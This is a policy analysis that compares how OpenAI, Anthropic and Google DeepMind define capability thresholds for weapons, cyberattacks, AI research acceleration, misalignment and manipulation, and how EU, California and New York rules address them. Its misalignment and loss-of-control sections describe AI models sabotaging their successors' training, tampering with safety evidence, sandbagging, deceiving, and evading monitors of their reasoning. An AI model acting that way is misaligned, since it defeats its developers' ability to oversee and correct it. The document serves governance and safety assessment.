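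Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which a developer uses 3 times as much computing power and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient. The two gains multiply, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9 times. A second such year brings the total to 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling the rate fits both years into one, so the yearly gain rises from 9 times to 81 times rather than 18.

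If computing power still only tripled that year, because data centers take time to build, algorithms would have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient. That is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. On these figures, algorithmic research would have to triple its pace for overall progress to double.

OpenAI's High level roughly measures researchers' productivity, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic notes that doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. If a company gave every researcher an excellent assistant but experiments still had to wait for computing time, its model would be High under OpenAI's wording but fall far short of Anthropic's threshold.

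OpenAI's Critical level requires fully automated AI research, and either of two signs is enough. One is an agent that does a research scientist's work at a superhuman level. The other is a full generation of improvement, such as from its o1 model to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

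OpenAI's speed test for Critical is five times the pace, far beyond Anthropic's doubling. In Anthropic's example, five times the pace for a whole year would mean a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000 times. A model that tripled the pace could cross Anthropic's threshold and still fall well short of OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind has two CCLs for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates. The framework doesn't specify how large a speedup counts as substantial. On a literal reading, a newly trained model can't reach this level, however capable, until researchers have used it long enough to speed up progress.

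Google DeepMind's automation level requires a model to be able to do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost as the people on that team. If AI could do all the research at either company but cost four times as much as the researchers, it would count as a replacement under Anthropic's threshold but probably not under Google DeepMind's.

### Misalignment

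A misaligned model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's threshold for this danger depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. AI systems cross it if people rely on them heavily, they have extensive access to sensitive assets, and they have a moderate capacity to act autonomously and deceive. It must also be plausible that their sabotage could make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely.

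Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how developers train its successors or tamper with the evidence about their safety. If one company used a model to run its training and another used the same model to answer customers' emails, only the first would be likely to cross the threshold, so testing the model alone could not show whether a company had crossed it.

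Google DeepMind's TCL for models that can evade basic oversight concerns only the model's abilities. It applies once the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control, so both companies act on a possibility without waiting for proof that a model intends harm. Google DeepMind's level, though, would also apply to the model that answers emails.

OpenAI has no level for misalignment, though it lists possible responses to some related abilities in its research categories. For example, if a model can carry out a long, harmful series of actions without direction and is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI may require a report on its safeguards against misalignment. A model that was good at evading oversight but below High in every tracked category would have no level under OpenAI's scheme.

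### Manipulation

Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has a capability level for manipulation. A model reaches this exploratory CCL if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. The framework doesn't list the contexts. It recommends relatively light security for such a model, on the grounds that the harm would build slowly and society could defend itself.

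OpenAI graded persuasion until April 2025, when its recent models had already reached Medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate framework that covers harmful manipulation and loss of control to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI therefore still assesses manipulation, but the results cannot place a model at High or Critical. Anthropic's policy has no manipulation threshold.

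### The crosswalk

In the table below, "close" means a model that meets one threshold would normally meet the other. "Partial" means the thresholds overlap, but a model could meet one and miss the other because their wording differs. "Absent" means at least one of the two companies has no threshold at that step.

| Domain and step | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
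|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons attacks below the severe scale | Absent: neither has one | Absent: Google DeepMind only | Absent: Google DeepMind only |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Close: similar novices, though Anthropic adds deployment | Partial: training or resources | Partial: training or resources |
| New weapons, or weapons made without human help | Partial: helping an expert or replacing one | Absent: no second level at Google DeepMind | Absent: no second level at Google DeepMind |
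| Cyberattacks, lower step | Absent: OpenAI only | Partial: automation or expected harm | Absent: Google DeepMind only |
| Cyberattacks, higher step | Absent: OpenAI only | Absent: OpenAI only | Absent: neither has one |
| Faster AI research | Partial: help for staff or doubled progress | Partial: help for staff or faster progress | Partial: doubled or "substantially" faster progress |
| Fully automated AI research | Partial: five times the pace or twice | Partial: superhuman ability or comparable cost | Partial: up to five times the cost or about the same |
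| Misalignment | Absent: OpenAI has no level | Absent: OpenAI has no level | Partial: ability in a given use or ability alone |
| Manipulation | Absent: neither has one | Absent: Google DeepMind only | Absent: Google DeepMind only |

The one close match is strongest for biological weapons and weaker for chemical ones, where the two companies' scales of harm are furthest apart.

Some partial matches hold in only one direction. A model that could replace any Google research team at about the same cost could very likely replace Anthropic's researchers for less than five times what they cost. But a model that crossed Anthropic's threshold by doubling the rate of progress, or by replacing people at four times the cost, might not reach Google DeepMind's automation level. A crosswalk that recorded only "partial" would not show an assessor which way a finding carries over.

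### GPT-6 Astra under the three schemes

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) when it released the model in September. It rated Astra in each tracked category: Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

To test Astra's cybersecurity capabilities, OpenAI's experts asked it to break into widely used, hardened software without giving it any ideas. Within 29 hours, it had found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack. The experts then discovered that the test version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

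Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The companies' targets and methods differed, so their findings don't contradict each other. They do show how much the distinction between High and Critical depends on what counts as "hardened".

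#### What the Critical rating triggered

Besides the delays in training and the monitoring of internal work, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra. It also required the model to pass an alignment test before staff could use it, and restricted internal use at first. Work that didn't meet the new rules had to stop until it did.

OpenAI's monitors for outside users can't stop a task in every setting. On some API requests, for example, they can only send an alert.

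OpenAI also let some customers do more with Astra than others. On a test of creating demonstration attacks, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks under the ordinary safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, a program for vetted defenders. Astra's rating is the same in both cases because it describes the model's capability, not what a particular customer can get from it.

#### Where the other schemes would put it

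Google DeepMind would very likely place Astra at its cyber CCL, because a model that can break into a current browser on its own should raise the expected harm from serious attacks compared with a world without generative AI. When OpenAI designed the safeguards, it studied attacks this serious, including a self-spreading attack on a widely used system and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international finance.

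Google DeepMind would probably place GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, at the same CCL. Its scheme has a single cyber level, so it would not distinguish OpenAI's High from its Critical. Anthropic's scheme has no cyber threshold for either model to cross.

The evidence is less definite in biology. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory knowledge, and on three of them Astra exceeded the score that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. On 322 virology questions, for example, it scored 56 percent, or 63 percent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The warning score was 31 percent, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, but said that laboratory trials with people might still change its conclusion.

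Anthropic would probably count Astra as crossing its known-weapons threshold on similar reasoning, though it would also need evidence about deploying a weapon, and three of the four tests cover only laboratory work. Google DeepMind couldn't place Astra from these scores. It would first have to estimate how much harm the knowledge could lead to. Depending on that estimate, Astra might be at the weapons CCL, at the TCL, or below both.

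Astra scored below the warning level on all four of OpenAI's current tests for Critical biological capability, which measure skills such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Anthropic would probably also place the model below its novel-weapons threshold, since a model that is weak at design can't replace a specialist from design through dissemination.

### Newer OpenAI models, Claude and Gemini

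In self-improvement, GPT-6 Astra resolved 78 percent of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days. The result was below OpenAI's warning score for the High capability level.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the ratings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Only GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High in self-improvement, and it is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public.

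This rating doesn't establish where GPT-6.2 Astra would fall in either of the other schemes. Anthropic would ask whether the model could replace a whole research staff or had doubled the rate of progress, and a model can be an excellent assistant without doing either. Google DeepMind would ask whether using the model had already sped up progress substantially. Answering that requires OpenAI's internal records, which the rating doesn't include.

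Anthropic's findings are also hard to translate into OpenAI's levels. In early 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, using a threshold it has since replaced. Even at the time, OpenAI couldn't have inferred from this finding whether the model was below High, because an assistant can speed up every researcher without being able to do anyone's whole job.

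Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack on a corporate network more often than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had placed in a formal cyber tier. If the simulated network counts as a reasonably hardened target, Mythos Preview would be High or above under OpenAI's wording. The simulation can't establish whether the model was Critical, because that tier requires finding unknown flaws in real critical systems or devising a new strategy against a hardened target.

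Google DeepMind's cyber CCL covers a range of capability that spans more than one OpenAI level. If Google DeepMind found that a Gemini model had reached the CCL, OpenAI couldn't tell from that alone whether to treat the model as High or Critical. The model could even be below High if it reached the CCL by coaching amateurs. OpenAI would have to test the model itself or see Google DeepMind's evidence.

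## The case for building the scale from industry practice

AI developers have the models and the test results, and some have spent three years applying capability levels to real products. Supporters of building the common scale from industry practice argue that this experience would be hard to replace. OpenAI, for example, dropped its two lowest levels after finding in use that it didn't need them. A committee starting without that experience might well write several unnecessary levels.

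Developers can also gather evidence that outsiders can't. They can test a model before anyone else has access to it, decide how much computing power to spend on elicitation, and check how far the model has sped up their own research. An outside body would need a lot of money to match this. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American organization to test the most powerful models before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he expected most of its funding to come from industry, because the organization would have to pay for top technical staff and large-scale testing.

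Careful companies also have a reason to want shared thresholds. In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic measured biological uplift against the tools of a fixed year, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared their models with the tools available at the time. The Frontier Model Forum warned that developers might be unable to sustain a fixed baseline without industry-wide or international standards, since competitors could go ahead with weaker safeguards. If every developer used the same fixed year, none would lose ground to the others by keeping to it.

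### What companies promised at Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were voluntary and separate from the statement that governments issued there. The companies agreed to set thresholds, but not to use the same ones. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI from the United States, Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined later, including the chipmaker NVIDIA.

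In Pistillo's summary, each company promised to assess its models' risks, define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable unless adequately mitigated, and apply the mitigations. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

Each company sets its own thresholds. It should take advice, including from its home government where appropriate, and explain how it chose them, but they don't have to match any other company's. A company may define a threshold partly by the setting in which people will use the model. Two signatories could therefore both keep their promise and still have thresholds that are very hard to compare.

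The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum counted twelve published frameworks that April, and METR found the same twelve in December. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung also signed but are in neither group. Only nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, so fewer than half of the twenty signatories had published anything that a common scale could draw on directly.

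Later summits did little to align the thresholds. The Paris summit produced no common threshold, and in New Delhi in February 2026 companies made new voluntary commitments on testing in more languages and on data about how people use AI.

### How much the frameworks share

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is the best evidence that AI developers have a shared structure to build on. It records which of nine elements each of the twelve developers' policies contains.

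| Element | Policies that contain it | Policies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on release | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation in testing | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
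| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | None |

Six of the policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. These companies could use a common scale without inventing a new way of working.

However, METR recorded only whether each policy covers an element, not how strictly. Elicitation is the element in the table that the fewest policies cover, even though changing the computing budget alone can make a model look much more or less capable. A scale drawn from these policies would need a rule for elicitation during testing, which five of the twelve policies lack.

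Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, tried to measure how much the same twelve policies commit companies to. They drew 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each policy from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34 percent overall, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, the median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8.

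They also calculated that a company would score 51 percent, almost three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest-scoring company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
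| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The overall result supports building on industry practice, since companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. But thresholds belong to the second area, where the best provisions of all twelve companies together score no higher than OpenAI's policy alone. No company reached even 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company can copy a good governance structure from a competitor, but on these scores no company has a well-specified threshold to copy.

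The individual scores and the ranking are probably less reliable than the finding that all twelve companies share certain weaknesses. The scores involve judgment, the criteria describe an ideal that no AI company was expected to meet yet, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. SaferAI looked only at the frameworks, whereas other raters also considered evidence such as published safety research.

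Both comparisons used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has agreed

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place for companies to turn their policies into one scale. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its stated main tasks include identifying best practices and supporting standards development. It wants companies to apply their frameworks in similar ways so that outsiders can compare the companies' assurances.

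Much of its work has gone into vocabulary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares four kinds of threshold:

- A compute threshold limits the computing power used in training. Companies can measure it easily, but it may miss a small, dangerous model and catch a large, harmless one.
- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, but AI developers have little data for estimating either.
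- An outcome-based threshold starts from a particular disaster and asks whether the model could make it possible.
- A capability threshold says less about the actual harm than a risk threshold would, but developers can test for it, and most frameworks use this kind.

Four months later the Forum made a distinction that matters more for a common scale, between two kinds of threshold. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company released the model without further safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the company uses an acceptable development or deployment threshold to decide whether the safeguards are good enough to continue training or release the model. Meta gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example of an enabling ability. It then rates the model's risk as Moderate, High or Critical for the planned kind of release, such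 as limited access or publishing the weights.

Companies could share the thresholds that define a model's capability level and keep their own thresholds for deciding whether to release it. A model's level would then mean the same thing at every company, even though one might release the model and another might hold it back.

#### The biosafety threshold

The Frontier Model Forum has come closest to a common threshold in biology. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that the six members' frameworks typically used slight variations on one threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Crossing it is a reason for more assessment or stronger safeguards, but doesn't establish that an attack is feasible, because an attacker would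 still need a laboratory and dangerous materials.

The Forum also listed abilities that would suggest a model had crossed the threshold, including expert-level scientific reasoning about possible threats, help with acquiring materials and equipment, help with designing or releasing a weapon, and biological research done by the model alone. It recommended judging several kinds of evidence together, but thought it was still unclear which combination would be enough.

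It also did not define "significantly" or choose a baseline, so two members that adopted the threshold could still disagree about whether a model met it, as the invented companies Alder and Birch did.

The Forum's wording also obscures a difference between its members' thresholds. A model that could only help someone spread a pathogen they already had would meet the Forum's description, which uses the words "obtain, produce, or deploy". It wouldn't meet OpenAI's threshold, which concerns creating a threat, or Amazon's at the time, which required help to "produce and deploy" a weapon. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both reworded their weapons thresholds since the Forum compared them.

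#### The cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) identifies two core thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can complete a whole attack without human intervention. The Forum describes this as an emerging consensus.

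The members' own wordings, which the Forum reproduces as they stood in January, differ more than that suggests. Only Amazon's and Microsoft's mention the attacker's skill, and Amazon's describes a "moderately skilled" person with undergraduate-level knowledge of the subject. Google DeepMind's threshold mentions neither skill nor automation. Meta has one threshold for the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network and another for widespread economic damage from scams. Anthropic's entry covers models that significantly enhance or automate destructive attacks, but the company rewrote its policy that same month, and the current version has no cyber threshold.

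The companies also use different tests. The Forum gives an incomplete list of nine public benchmarks from members' work on cyber risk, and seven of them were each cited by only one member. The only one that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all cited was SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes ordinary software bugs. Developers also give their models different tools and instructions in hacking exercises, which the Forum acknowledges makes results hard to compare. Some of the variety is deliberate. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers choose their methods based partly on their resources, the abilities they expect to find and how they plan to release the model.

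The cyber report suggests one procedure that members could share. They would first use training compute to pick out models worth examining, then compare each one's benchmark results with those of an agreed reference model to see whether it was materially more capable. They could use this procedure to decide when to look closely at a model, but not what level to give it.

#### A common line or a common vocabulary?

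The Forum's members have agreed on which domains belong in a framework, on terms for discussing thresholds, and on a general approach to gathering evidence. In biology and cybersecurity, they also have a rough description of the first point of danger. But they have not agreed on a threshold precise enough that two companies applying it would reach the same finding. The Forum's papers also describe members' practices without requiring members to follow them.

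Progress on the missing details has been slow. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum said it might be useful to establish a consensus on what counts as "significant" uplift, and it repeated this in the same words in February 2026. Judging by the titles in its *Publications*, it had issued nothing more on thresholds by the end of July.

Supporters can reply that fairly little remains to be decided. The members already know which kinds of attacker and attack they have in mind, and would still have to choose a baseline year, a type of test and the size of effect that counts. This argument seems right for biological weapons, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are already close. It's less convincing for AI research, where one company measures how much AI helps its staff and another measures the pace of progress.

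Pistillo proposes replacing broad capability levels with "precursory capabilities", the component abilities that a dangerous capability depends on. The Forum could agree on a preliminary list of them, and standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could then develop it into a formal taxonomy. Assessors might find it easier to agree on whether a model can troubleshoot a particular laboratory method than on whether it gives "meaningful" help with a weapon. They would still have to decide which combinations of components make a model dangerous.

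### Companies might choose convenient thresholds

A company that helps write the scale has an interest in where the thresholds are set, because a threshold just above its next model's abilities would impose no burden on it. Stelling and colleagues point to xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but outsiders would have the same reason for suspicion if companies could revise a common scale as freely.

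Smaller companies have a different worry. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as The Straits Times reported. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few rivals deciding what they are. Cohere's framework scored lowest of the twelve, but his point doesn't depend on that. A large company could favor levels that require tests a small competitor can't afford.

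Negotiators who need every company's consent may also agree on very little. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept only the steps at which all three now have a threshold, their scale would cover known chemical and biological weapons and two stages of AI research. It would leave out cyberattacks, although OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026. If they kept every step that any of them has, each would have to accept thresholds it has so far chosen not to adopt.

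There is some evidence that companies will accept setbacks under rules they wrote themselves. OpenAI delayed training in August 2026 partly because it could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical level OpenAI had defined. However, OpenAI was free to decide what the delay would involve.

The other reply is to make an outside body responsible for the scale. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Hassabis, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted independent testing of frontier models and a body that would set standards and certify compliance. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that their companies planned to create such a body themselves by early 2027, without government oversight.

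Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reported tasks don't include setting common capability levels, though shared tests would remove one reason companies reach different findings.

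The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which American brokerage firms use to regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The reports left the new body's enforcement powers unclear. Without such powers or a supervisor, it would be a weak answer to the criticism that companies choose their own thresholds.

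### Competition law

Competitors who agree on when to hold back a product risk breaking competition law. In the United States, official guidelines from 2000 explained which kinds of collaboration were acceptable. According to CEI, a free-market advocacy group, the government withdrew them in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them, and the two federal competition agencies have since opened an inquiry into new ones. Companies can ask the agencies for an opinion on a particular plan, but Just Security notes that this often takes months.

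Some cooperation continues anyway. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. The International Center for Law & Economics, which argues for clearer rules, points out that even in this case the companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that clarity would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards."

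The antitrust risk probably depends on what the companies agree to. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines Anthropic's suggestion of a coordinated pause in AI development, which antitrust law might prevent. An agreement on who counts as a novice or which year's tools to use as a baseline would leave each company free to decide what to sell, so it should be much easier to defend.

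On that reasoning, companies could write the definitions and tests for a common scale themselves. Their legal position would be weaker if they also agreed on which models to withhold at each level, unless a government approved the agreement or itself required them to withhold those models.

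## The case for a scale set by governments and standards bodies

A company that decides how dangerous a model may be before it needs stronger safeguards also decides how much risk everyone else will bear. People who want public authorities to set the scale think companies have no right to make that choice. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that governments and public deliberation should settle it, because a company under competitive pressure has reasons to cut corners.

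The Oxford memo also points out that each company judges its own models, while society bears the risk from all of them. Suppose five companies each accept a 1 percent yearly chance that their models will contribute to a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. No company chose that figure, and it would not appear in any of their frameworks. A government could combine the risks only if the companies measured them in the same way.

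A scale set by law would also bind companies that don't volunteer, such as the Seoul signatories that never published a framework. Companies that followed it would run less antitrust risk than if they had agreed on a scale among themselves.

Governments first tried jointly to set common thresholds through a plan in their ministerial statement at Seoul in May 2024, but the plan had produced none by the French summit. Laws passed since then in Europe and the United States are a better test of what public authorities can do.

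### Four risks and no fixed tiers in the EU

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet those duties, but companies can choose another, and following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that they have complied with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to models and recalling them, began on August 2, 2026.

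Every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on capabilities, though it may add other measures such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.

The company must also describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It must leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. It may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

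The Code doesn't specify where any tier begins. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must decide in advance, so they can't relax their criteria just before a release. This protection is fairly weak, because a company can finish its first framework as little as two weeks before the model goes on the market. It can also revise the framework later if it explains the change and sends the new version to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, within five business days.

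Alder and Birch, the invented companies that drew opposite conclusions from the same data, could therefore both follow the Code without changing their baselines. But the Code would let a regulator see why they disagreed. Each company would have to send the AI Office a report explaining how it ran and scored its tests and how it elicited the model's abilities, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

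The Code is much more specific about security. It requires a company to protect its model weights against attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million to spend and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. None of the three companies' frameworks describes the person who might misuse a model in nearly as much detail. If European drafters could define a hacking team this precisely, they could presumably define a novice and a baseline too.

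The security commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights can already be downloaded. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have their own rule for when a competitor's weaker safeguards justify lowering theirs. The exemption gives all signatories the same rule, at least for security.

### California and New York put numbers on the harm

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses numerical thresholds to define catastrophic risk. The law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA archive of AI laws, 2025).

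The model must contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law says these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so tiers are optional.

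An earlier draft went further in some respects. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators responded to opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also folded the bill's separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into its definition of catastrophic risk. The second change removed the part of the bill closest to a capability threshold. Another Assembly analysis shows that a previous draft had not prescribed particular standards for companies' safety plans either.

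New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original bill set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the legislature then amended it to match California's law. As a result, the two states require identical frameworks and share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

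New York's law is stricter in some details. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

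The two states show that governments can harmonize their rules quickly when one is willing to copy the other. A commentator in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* thought the result might provide the "bones of a consensus approach" for a federal law. But the states have harmonized only the size of the harm. Two developers could agree that 50 casualties is catastrophic and still disagree about whether a model makes an attack of that size more likely.

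California partly settles which baseline to use. Its definition excludes the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer can't use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, so it wouldn't help Birch, which compared its model with the best free AI model. The exclusion applies only to information, so it doesn't cover a model that carries out an attack itself. It also doesn't fix a year for the comparison.

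The American and European lists of risks also differ. The EU's list includes manipulation, which neither state's definition covers. The states' cyber category concerns models acting largely unsupervised, whereas the EU's also includes models that help people carry out attacks. An AI system that coached a criminal through an attack on a power grid would fall under the EU's cyber risk, but probably not under California's.

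### How OpenAI restated its levels for regulators

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026, to meet such laws. It serves as the company's framework for California and as the public summary of its fuller framework for the EU. In it, OpenAI sorts most of the EU's four risks into three tiers.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No more help than public resources give, or material help with known methods | Nearly the same as High, but specifies uplift to "small organizations" | Nearly the same as Critical |
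| Weapons | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Nearly the same as High, including the 2021 baseline | Nearly the same as Critical |
| Loss of control | Handles complex tasks below expert standard; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks; reliably evades detection | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |
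| Manipulation | None | None | None |

For weapons and cyberattacks, OpenAI kept the capability descriptions it already had, although the legal definition of harm is far broader than its own. Where the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, the governance framework uses 50 fatalities or $1 billion. (California also counts serious injuries towards the 50.)

Suppose a model helped an expert chemist carry out an attack that would kill 60 people. California law would count that as a catastrophe, but the model might only be at Tier 1, which includes minor uplift to experts. OpenAI could still decide that the remaining risk was unacceptable, because it considers more than the tier. Even so, California's lower legal threshold for harm doesn't seem to have changed OpenAI's capability thresholds.

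The new framework adds three tiers for loss of control, based partly on abilities such as sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which have no levels in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

These loss-of-control tiers don't correspond to the High and Critical levels for self-improvement. A model can reach High by being an excellent research assistant, but Tier 2 also describes an ability to avoid detection, including by people monitoring the model's written reasoning. So GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating in self-improvement doesn't show that it is at Tier 2 for loss of control.

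OpenAI gives no tiers for manipulation, saying that monitoring after release may address the risk better than tests beforehand. The Code lets a company use other criteria instead of tiers only for risks outside the Code's list of four, and manipulation is on that list. Unless the fuller version sent to the AI Office contains manipulation tiers, OpenAI hasn't done what the Code requires.

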